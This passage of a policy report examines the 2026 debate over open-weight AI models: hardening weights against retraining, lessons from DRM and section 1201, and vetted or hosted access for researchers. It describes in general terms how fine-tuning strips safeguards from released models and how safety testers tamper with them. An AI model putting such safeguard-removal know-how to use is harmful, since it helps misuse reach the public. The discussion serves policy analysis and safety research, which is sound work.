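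Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They wrote that open weights strengthen competition and let customers adapt models without being locked in to one provider. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined to sign.

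Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning them. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but disputed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might quickly weaponise a virus while a defence took years to develop.

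In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accused Amodei of opposing a ban while asking for measures that would have much the same effect. He argued that if tests can find dangerous abilities wherever they came from, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper rivals. He accepted that there are legitimate reasons for testing but warned that a legal requirement could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

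| | A ban on open-weight models | Testing | Adapting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry letter | Against | For benchmarks and adversarial testing; no call for a legal requirement | One of the main benefits |
| Amodei | Against | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models | Agrees that open weights give customers more control |
| Masnick | Against | Accepts the reasons, but fears that a mandate would shut out small developers | Lets users correct political influence in Chinese models |

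The letter and Masnick's article don't discuss making models hard to retrain, and Amodei only mentions research into safer open weights. But hardening would affect arguments on both sides. Masnick plays down fears of Chinese government influence partly because users who run a model themselves can adjust it, which hardening would make more difficult. The letter says many researchers can examine and improve open models. They could still examine a hardened model, but repairing it would be more difficult.

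Most participants in the debate have something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights, and quotes critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who say safety rules could amount to regulatory capture. These interests don't determine whether the participants' arguments are correct. Amodei's point that a ban on American businesses wouldn't stop criminals is sound even though Anthropic competes with open models.

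Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) warned that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the US and hand leadership in open models to other countries. Requiring only open models to be made hard to retrain might have that effect, depending on how much compliance cost.

Gladstein (2026) argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, that open models matter to people under authoritarian rule. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. An activist planning a protest can't safely send her plans to a company that a government could order to hand them over, and many people under authoritarian rule don't have a credit card that a hosted service would accept. She mainly needs to run a model privately, which she could do with many hardened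 models. She couldn't do it with one hardened with SpecDef if she needed a quantized copy to fit on her laptop.

#### Testing could become a reason to harden

Amodei's proposal applies the same rule to open and closed models, but its effect on open models would depend on whether testers fine-tune them first. If they test each model as released, an open model with ordinary refusals could pass and then lose those refusals when someone fine-tunes it. If they fine-tune it before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the developer might have to filter its training data, harden the model or keep it closed. A law could therefore push developers towards hardening even if it didn't explicitly require it.

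Testing would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue, as Masnick fears. If testing cost $2 million per model, a developer with $10 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on one release, while a developer with $10 billion would spend 0.02%. Amodei welcomes proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption would remove most of this burden, but a small company with a very capable open model would still have to pay for testing. That kind of company could seriously compete with the largest ones.

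### Do any laws ask for tamper resistance?

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example.

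The code also calls for developers to take account of how they release a model, but it does not prescribe a hardening method. A developer might comply by filtering its training data, or by showing that its model isn't dangerous even after retraining. The requirement that safeguards survive attack also doesn't determine whether a company can still train the model on insurance claims.

For smaller models, the Act excuses developers from some paperwork if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence that allows modification. This condition concerns the licence, so a developer could probably harden a model against retraining and keep the exemption, even if the model became very hard to modify.

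California nearly imposed a broader duty. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from both their models and derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned within a certain limit. Open-source advocates objected that developers would be responsible for changes they couldn't control. Hardening would have been one of the few ways for an open-weight developer to show it had taken care.

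The main American measures on open-weight models in 2026 have been about China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees' recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) reports that as of October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans.

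#### Duties of people who modify models

Someone who modifies a model can also take on duties under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested treating the modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

Very few of the people in this report would reach that limit. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so an insurer that fully fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on 50 million tokens would use about one 300,000th of the original computation. It would have to train 100,000 times as long to reach the limit of one third. Even if hardening made the fine-tuning take 100 times as long, the insurer would still be far below it.

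People who strip out safeguards would usually fall below the EU's threshold for counting as the provider of a new model, too. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models' missing abilities with less than half a percent of the tokens used in pretraining. If someone did the same to a large language model and published the result, the EU's duty to make safeguards robust would probably stay with the original developer.

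## What does the history of digital rights management suggest?

Film, music and games companies have spent decades trying to control copies that their customers already hold, much as a developer does when it makes an open-weight model hard to retrain. Their locks, known as digital rights management (DRM), have rarely kept a popular work off the internet for long, although some have paid for themselves by delaying piracy for a few weeks. The American law that protects these locks has also caused trouble for security researchers since 2001, and it might apply to some models that are made hard to retrain.

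### Break once, break everywhere

A company that uses DRM typically sells an encrypted file with a licence, which might let the customer play a film on three devices or use a program for an hour. Approved software on the customer's device checks the licence and decrypts the file. The customer, whom DRM is meant to restrict, therefore owns a device that holds both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it.

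Biddle, England and colleagues, all then at Microsoft, set out the classic criticism of digital rights management (DRM) in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They assumed that some buyers of any widely sold work will be able to copy it, that people will copy whatever interests them if they can, and that fast connections will carry the copies to everyone else. Only the first copier then needs any skill. A trick that defeats one copy of a DRM system often defeats every copy, a weakness they call "break-once, break everywhere". Code for breaking the lock on DVDs spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although developing it was in principle a crime in the United States.

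Digital rights management (DRM) inconvenienced honest customers but not pirates. A locked song played only where the licence allowed, so stronger locks made it less attractive than a free pirated copy that played on any device. Biddle and colleagues predicted that vendors competing with pirates would probably earn more by selling unprotected files. Programs that ran only with a dongle, a small device plugged into the computer, had already lost sales to unprotected rivals. But people accepted DRM when the terms suited them. DVDs, for example, sold extremely well despite their lock.

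Even weak copy protection can work if copies spread slowly. When people share only within small, separate groups, each group has to break the protection for itself, but no protection is useful if copies reach everyone at once. Altered AI models spread almost that easily, because anyone can search Hugging Face for a model without safeguards. However, a central site is an easy target for legal action, as the court orders against the music-sharing service Napster showed. The hardware that large models need also slows their spread, whereas almost any computer could play a stolen song.

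### When record labels dropped their locks

The four major record labels removed DRM from their catalogues at different times. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing albums without DRM with albums that still had it. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect = (change in sales where the label dropped DRM) − (change in sales where the label kept it)

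Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the labels equally, such as growth in online shopping. The sample covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*. Dropping DRM raised digital sales by 10% on average, and Zhang kept that figure in the published version. Lower-selling albums gained 30%, while top sellers gained nothing. This may be because sharing introduces listeners to musicians they haven't heard of, which does little for musicians who are already famous.

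The labels chose when to drop DRM, so other things they did at the same time could explain some of the gain. Buyers could also copy most of the same songs from unprotected CDs, so DRM was preventing little piracy. Something similar applies to a hardened model when people can download an equally capable unhardened one. The result for obscure albums may also apply to models. A little-known developer relies on other people to adapt and recommend its models, so it would probably lose more by hardening them than Alibaba would.

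### What a few weeks of protection are worth

A new computer game has no unprotected copy until someone cracks it, so DRM has more to protect. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games that used a DRM system called Denuvo and were released on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a game 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost 5%.

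These estimates assume that the timing of cracks is largely random. TweakTown quotes Volckmann as relying on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", and heise online reports that pirates did not crack expensive or well-reviewed games any sooner than others. Slashdot puts the average loss at 19%, but heise online puts it at 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. Volckmann also had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts.

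Volckmann's findings are compatible with Zhang's. Every game in Volckmann's study had Denuvo, so comparing games cracked early with games cracked late shows what piracy costs but not how many honest customers Denuvo drove away. Zhang's comparison includes both effects.

A short-lived lock suits games because most of their sales come early. The table uses invented figures to show how much of a game's sales and how much of an AI model's misuse would occur before the lock broke. It assumes that the game's sales fall by a fifth each week and that the misuse is spread evenly over three years.

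| The lock lasts | Share of the game's revenue | Share of the model's misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 74% | 4% |
| 12 weeks | 93% | 8% |
| 1 year | Nearly 100% | 33% |

People who want to misuse a model can also wait. A player may pay full price to avoid waiting six weeks for a pirated copy, but a fraudster loses little by starting six weeks later. A temporary lock on a model is therefore worth much less than one on a game, unless somebody uses the delay to prepare. Software companies might be able to fix many of the flaws that a new model can find if they had twelve weeks, but vaccine developers would usually need longer.

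Volckmann also concludes that a publisher could remove the unpopular lock after twelve weeks at almost no cost, because the game earns so little by then. This may be more useful to AI developers. A developer could likewise publish the weights from before the hardening once equally capable unhardened models were available, since the hardening would then prevent little misuse. Companies that had built on the hardened version would have to repeat their fine-tuning to benefit, but the restriction would be temporary. The developer would first need to check that the other models matched its own on the dangerous subject, because it could not take back the unhardened weights once they were published.

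### How the law affected researchers

Congress gave DRM legal protection in 1998, in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains that people may not normally bypass a technical lock that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Breaking the lock can be illegal even if the person then uses the work in a way that copyright law allows.

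In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to attack the watermarks it planned to use to prevent copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that defeated several of them and gave up its claim to the prize money so that it could publish. In April 2001 the recording industry's trade association warned the team that presenting its paper at a conference could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers withdrew the paper and later sued for the right to publish it. They presented it that August, after the industry said it would not sue them. A judge then dismissed their case, so no court decided whether presenting the paper was lawful.

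The law also delayed warnings to the public. In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman found that copy-protection software on some Sony BMG music CDs hid itself on buyers' computers and exposed them to attack. They held back their findings for several weeks while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA, and another researcher published first.

#### Exemptions

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. One granted in 2006 allowed people to test CDs like Sony BMG's for security flaws. A much broader exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists 27 exemptions now up for renewal, including ones for captioning films for disabled students, repairing farm vehicles and preserving old video games. The locks had obstructed all of these uses because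 they block access regardless of its purpose.

*Unbalanced Interests* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that in the 2023–2024 round, dozens of organisations spent thousands of hours just applying for exemptions for activities that were already lawful under the rest of copyright law. The groups then have to apply again three years later. Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends users' control of software, describes renewing its exemptions for televisions, routers and medical devices in *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026).

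An exemption also covers only the act of breaking a lock. Other parts of section 1201 ban making or distributing tools for breaking locks, and the three-yearly process can't lift those bans. A farmer may be allowed to unlock a tractor's software and still have trouble finding anyone who can legally supply the tools. If the same rules applied to models, an exemption would help a well-equipped laboratory much more than a student who needed somebody else's code.

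#### The 2024 request for AI research

AI researchers asked for their own exemption in the 2023–2024 round, to protect research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which includes testing for bias and harmful output. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online platforms. A company can close a researcher's account without relying on section 1201, so an exemption would not have reopened it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, had supported an exemption modelled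 on the one for security research.

The refusal was a smaller setback for researchers than it sounds. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog, in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), that the research fell outside section 1201 and that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself. According to Security Magazine, the Office also said that common AI research techniques don't violate the section. Some legal uncertainty remains for research on bias and similar faults. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that existing legal protections are generally limited to security, so they may not cover research into whether a model ranks women's job applications lower.

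In the next round, now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security research exemption should therefore last until 2030. The Office has sorted requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with supporters' evidence due on 7 December 2026. Its overview names only the class on software repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again about AI research.

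### Could section 1201 cover hardened weights?

A developer that wanted to use section 1201 against someone who had undone its hardening would first have to show that copyright protects the weights. Whether it does appears to be unsettled. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes a 2025 federal appeals court ruling that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". A training program, not a person, sets the value of each weight in a language model. A developer could reply that people chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the settings, much as a programmer writes source code that another program converts into machine instructions. But that conversion follows what the programmer wrote, while training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights, which the developer can't predict. The cost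 of training doesn't help the developer, because American copyright protects originality and not effort.

The developer would also have to show that its hardening controls *access* to the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already read its weights and run it. In 2004 an appeals court considered a lock that the printer maker Lexmark had used to keep rival toner cartridges from working. The court ruled that the lock didn't control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software directly from its memory. By the same reasoning, methods such as TAR and SpecDef make weights hard to change but don't restrict access to them. Encrypted weights would be different, because users couldn't read them without a key.

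Section 1201's ban on tools could reach further than its ban on breaking locks. One part of it covers tools for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, including the right to make adaptations. If weights are copyrightable and a fine-tuned model counts as an adaptation, a developer could argue that hardening is such a measure. This part doesn't ban the act of defeating the measure, so a clinic could retrain its own copy without violating it. Researchers who published code for testing hardened models would face more legal risk.

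Many open-weight models, however, come with licences that allow modification, such as the Apache 2.0 licence OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Section 1201 applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority, and a developer would struggle to claim that users had no authority to make changes its own licence permits. A claim over TAR or SpecDef would therefore probably fail, while one over an encrypted model with a restrictive licence might succeed.

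Even a weak claim could discourage research, as the letter to Felten's team did. Companies are also still testing the section's limits. Google used it to sue SerpApi, which copies Google's search results for other companies to use. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but let Google refile it, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. A developer could spare researchers this worry by stating in its licence that they may remove the hardening and publish how they did it. That would give up very little protection, since copyright law is unlikely to deter criminals.

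### How far the comparison holds

DRM protects the seller's revenue, whereas hardening is meant to protect other people. The labels could judge from their own sales whether DRM was worth keeping, but an AI developer can't judge hardening that way, because most victims of a fraud or an attack are not its customers. Zhang's finding that sales rose without DRM therefore doesn't by itself count against hardening, since a developer could gain users by dropping its safeguards and leave the public worse off. The tolerable failure rate also differs. Stopping 90% of piracy is a success for a games publisher, and stopping 90% of frauds is also worthwhile, but the remaining 10% matters far more if a model could help someone start a pandemic.

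Hardening can be more selective than DRM. The lock on a DVD blocks copying of every scene, whether for resale or for a lecture. TAR can protect against retraining on one subject and still let an insurer train on insurance claims. But it restricts that subject whatever the purpose, so it hinders a vaccine laboratory with a legitimate need for the data, just as the DVD lock hinders a lecturer. SpecDef is the closest to ordinary DRM because it blocks retraining on everything.

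The comparison is weakest for pretraining data filtering. A film company has to deliver the whole film to every customer, so it can only hide the key. An AI developer can leave out knowledge that most of its users will never want, which leaves no key to find. Filtering also gives the developer no basis for a section 1201 claim, because adding knowledge to a model doesn't circumvent an access control.

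| Problem with DRM | Hardening against one subject | A lock on all retraining | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person can break it for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes, after supplying the missing knowledge |
| Honest users stay restricted | Mainly those near the subject | Everyone who retrains | Mainly those near the subject, who get a less knowledgeable model |
| The protected material is still there to recover | Usually | Yes | No, if the filter caught it all |
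| The law could be used against researchers | Unlikely to succeed | More plausible if the lock uses encryption | Very unlikely |

The first problem affects all three kinds of protection because people share the finished model. But while breaking a DRM system unlocks every film that uses it, an attacker would have to retrain each filtered model separately, though the same dataset would work for all of them.

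Open-weight AI developers are worse off than DRM vendors in one respect. Biddle and colleagues note that DRM vendors expect people to break their systems and design them to be updated. A games publisher can put a new version of its lock in the next patch. An open-weight developer can't update the copies people already have, so its protection has to withstand attacks invented after the model's release.

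Hardening is likely to burden law-abiding users the longest, as DRM did. Biddle and colleagues expected companies to avoid pirated material because most of them try to obey the law. A hospital would be similarly reluctant to run an altered model from an anonymous stranger, especially if the licence forbade it. It would keep using the official hardened version, and struggling to retrain it, long after criminals had switched to the altered copy.

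## Can vetted access spare researchers the cost?

A developer could publish a hardened or filtered model for everyone and let approved people use an unhardened one. Vetted access could help interpretability researchers and safety testers a good deal, even if the unhardened model never left a secure server. It would do less for hospitals and small companies that need a model on their own machines. Sending them copies of the unhardened weights would solve that problem, but a single leak would permanently defeat the purpose of the hardening.

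### The bird flu papers

Biologists considered a form of vetted access in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The US government began planning a way to give the full methods to scientists with a good reason to see them.

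Nobody set the system up. Flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that it was impractical, at least in the time available. It was unclear who would hold the full papers, who would choose the recipients and how to keep the details from spreading. American export controls exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, so withholding the methods could also have brought the papers under those controls. Health officials in countries where the virus was circulating had a strong claim to the details because they might help them spot dangerous strains.

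The board reviewed revised versions of both papers in March and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

AI developers can let researchers work with a model on someone else's computer without giving them a copy. The journals had no such option, because a scientist has to read a method to use it.

### GPT-2 and structured access

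In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the largest version because it might help people mass-produce fake news and reviews. It shared that version with a few research groups under a legal agreement and released larger versions to the public in stages, ending with the largest in November.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 before its full release and published their version to show that withholding the model was futile. A University of Washington team took a looser approach to restricting access to Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. Researchers could get the larger versions by emailing the team, which published them several months later.

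Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure", publishing some information and withholding the rest. He thinks this works badly for technology with both good and bad uses, because people usually learn either too little to use it or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers, for example, withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text when they released the chatbot DialoGPT, because its answers were often offensive. Users couldn't do anything with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it however they liked. A developer also can't take information back, and recipients can pass it on.

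Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a system without giving them enough to build a modified copy. It needs controls on how people use the system, and further controls to stop them from removing those. A hardened public release is an attempt to do this on the user's own hardware, which Shevlane considered very difficult. One of his examples is a 2019 method, similar to SpecDef, that adds weights to a model. These don't affect its performance unless someone alters them, which ruins it. He preferred to keep models on the developer's servers.

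By these definitions, letting approved researchers work on a hosted, unhardened model is structured access. Sending them the weights is selective disclosure and has the same weaknesses as the email system for Grover.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers or defenders more. An attacker gains little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain only if an effective defence exists and they can spread it at reasonable cost. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the research but not to do it themselves. If a model is released without hardening, these are the people who can run and fine-tune it but couldn't have got past the hardening. An expert who could have removed the hardening would only save some time.

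Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on the field. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, so publishing flaws tends to help defenders once the company has had time to respond. In biology there may be no defence to distribute, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Many uses of AI exploit social habits, which are also hard to change. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse for a significant fraction of risky AI research. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

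Vetted access is meant to help defenders without helping attackers. By this analysis, the case for it should be strongest in biology and weaker in computer security, where almost everyone who writes software is a defender. But AI has made software flaws much quicker to find. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and fix these flaws. If repairs are the bottleneck, giving defenders a head start is more valuable than it was when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

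They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same work. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. A developer might find this hard to accept because, as the earlier estimate of marginal risk shows, hardening one model prevents little misuse while similar unhardened models are available. But if every developer reasons that way, none will harden their models.

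### What companies offer now

Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up behind the Tinker fine-tuning service, published a release policy called *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026. It proposes widening access in steps, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one. It names three options: monitored access through an interface, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders. The steps have to come quickly, or what defenders learn from one model will be out of date before the next is released.

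Thinking Machines Lab had already published the weights of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. Before release, four outside organisations tested Inkling, and it was fine-tuned in a study to bring out the worst it could do. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The intermediate steps would therefore matter mostly for stronger models. Under this policy, a researcher who fails the vetting may only have to wait, because the company might later publish the weights. A developer that planned never to publish the unhardened version would permanently shut out researchers who failed its vetting.

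#### Computer security

OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Under Daybreak Blue, some of OpenAI's general models refuse less often when customers do defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and includes specialised models. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and use a physical security key, and OpenAI may still turn them down. Blue does not reduce refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

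Red is for approved businesses, which need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of customers would get that model at first. Access is easier for governments, since OpenAI promises Blue to every verified government entity at half price.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a plan to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is smaller, but the flaws it has found are evidence that it is being used. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations, each of which must meet security requirements. Anthropic says independent researchers can apply only for the lower, defensive tier of its broader Cyber Verification Program. Participants must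 normally let the company keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

#### Biology

OpenAI's biology programme admits only organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching among the permitted uses. Applicants confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff, including a named person responsible for those controls, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A university vaccine laboratory could probably meet these terms, but a retired virologist working alone could not.

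A more specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A third scheme offers select institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

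These programmes show that companies can vet people on a large scale. However, approved customers get a hosted model that refuses less often or knows more about their field. That would suit a toxicologist who only wants answers, but an interpretability researcher needs to see the model's activations.

### Looking inside a hosted model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run from Northeastern University, already offers hosted white-box access, which lets researchers read and change the activations of large open models running on a shared supercomputer. These models include Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which is far too large for one graphics card. The service is free to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the US National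 Science Foundation awarded $9 million for it. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes software for studying a model that runs on a server. A researcher writes ordinary code that marks where in the model to read or change something. The software turns the code into a list of operations and sends them to the server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, three lines of code activate three neurons in a Llama model, which makes it complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The software can also calculate gradients, update weights and run training loops.

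For some academics, vetted access would be better than having the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, scoring below 40% on MMLU. Stronger open models existed, but running them takes money and engineering. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to answer questions. A student who can't run such a model at home loses little if the unhardened version is available only on a server.

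NDIF doesn't have to keep weights secret, because anyone can already download the models it serves. A service for unhardened models would have to limit how much data leaves the server, which would hinder some research. The weights of the 405-billion-parameter Llama take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its activations at one layer take up about 33 kilobytes per token, so recording them for 100 million tokens to train a sparse autoencoder would produce 3.3 terabytes, four times the size of the model. A limit low enough to protect the weights would also prevent the researcher from downloading the recordings.

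The researcher could train the autoencoder on the server instead. Shevlane suggests a similar arrangement, in which researchers upload an analysis tool and the developer runs it and sends back the results. This works when the researcher knows in advance what to look for. Exploratory work, where researchers use each result to decide what to try next, would be slow if the developer had to approve every run.

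### Which jobs need the weights in hand?

The table assumes that approved people can use an unhardened model on a secure server. It covers the jobs from the start of this report and a few that came up later.

| Job | Would hosted access be enough? | What the user would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations, steering and probing | Yes, with white-box access | Freedom to take large recordings away |
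| Planting a flaw to test detection methods | Yes, if users can run their own training code | A model that other teams can download and check |
| Testing what a model can do after retraining | Mostly | Privacy from the developer they are testing |
| Testing new kinds of compression or tampering | Only if the host supports them | Freedom to try methods the host did not expect |
| Adapting a model to a minority language | Yes, for the training | Permission to publish the result |
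| Sorting an insurer's claims | Yes, if the insurer may send its data out | Control over price and continued service |
| Correcting a hospital's model | Only if the hospital can send out its examples | A corrected model on its own machines |

Publication is the main difficulty for academics. A linguist who fine-tunes the unhardened model on a server can measure how well it learns a language. But publishing the new weights would release an unhardened model, and a separate adapter would probably not work properly on the hardened version. Speakers of the language would then need access to the same server to use the fine-tuned model.

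A developer could avoid this by hardening the model again after fine-tuning it. The hospital pharmacy described earlier could send the developer its 2,000 staff-approved answers, which need not contain patient records. The developer would train the unhardened model on them, harden it and send it to the pharmacy. The second hardening would take seconds with SpecDef but would need a powerful machine with TAR. The pharmacy would get its repair and keep its patient records on site, but it would have to go back to the developer to fix the next fault.

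Fine-tuning services are also open to abuse. Casper and colleagues discuss using one as a step towards open release, so that the developer can see realistic misuse. In that setting, attackers have little reason to disguise their data, because the weights will soon be public anyway. They would have a strong reason to disguise it if the service were the only legal route to an unhardened model, and detecting disguised harmful training data is still an unsolved problem.

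Running some of a model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server could in principle help people who need to keep their data in-house. Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how hard it would be for a user to reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. The two computers must also exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Running an encrypted model on the user's machine is further from practical use, because current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

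Filtered models need a different arrangement, because the developer may have no unfiltered version to share. The developer could train a second model from scratch, which would roughly double the training cost, or continue training the filtered model on the documents it left out. A virologist who only wants to ask the model questions might just need those documents to put in the prompt.

### Who decides, and who is left out?

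Vetted access lets whoever grants it refuse a researcher. OpenAI wants to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and in its April announcement it promised clear criteria and more automatic checks. But its biology terms let it suspend a customer at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. A laboratory that builds a three-year project on the unhardened model has little protection if the company changes its mind.

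Shevlane accepts that structured access could concentrate power in developers, but doubts that open release spreads power as much as people assume. Anyone with a copy can use the model, but has no say in how others use it. He compares this to selling handcuffs to the public, which doesn't give ordinary people the power to arrest anyone. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that a central organisation could host many developers' models and decide who may use them.

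Vetted access answers part of the objection. But an interpretability researcher usually wants to study a model without asking permission, which open release allows. A government that controlled access could also abuse that power. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any American licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

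Current rules favour people who belong to large institutions, often American ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its higher security tier, and NDIF's free computing requires an American connection. NDIF's software is available worldwide, but a researcher in Nairobi has to find an American collaborator or supply her own hardware. Hardening would make this inequality worse, because today she can download an ordinary open model and do whatever her computer can handle.

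Suppose 5,000 honest researchers and 10 malicious people apply for access (these figures are invented). A check that wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants and admits 20% of the malicious ones would turn away 500 researchers and let in two attackers. Stricter checks might keep out both attackers but would probably reject more people without an institution behind them. Hosted access allows looser checks because the host can watch what attackers do and close their accounts, which it couldn't do if they had the weights.

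### Critics and safe harbours

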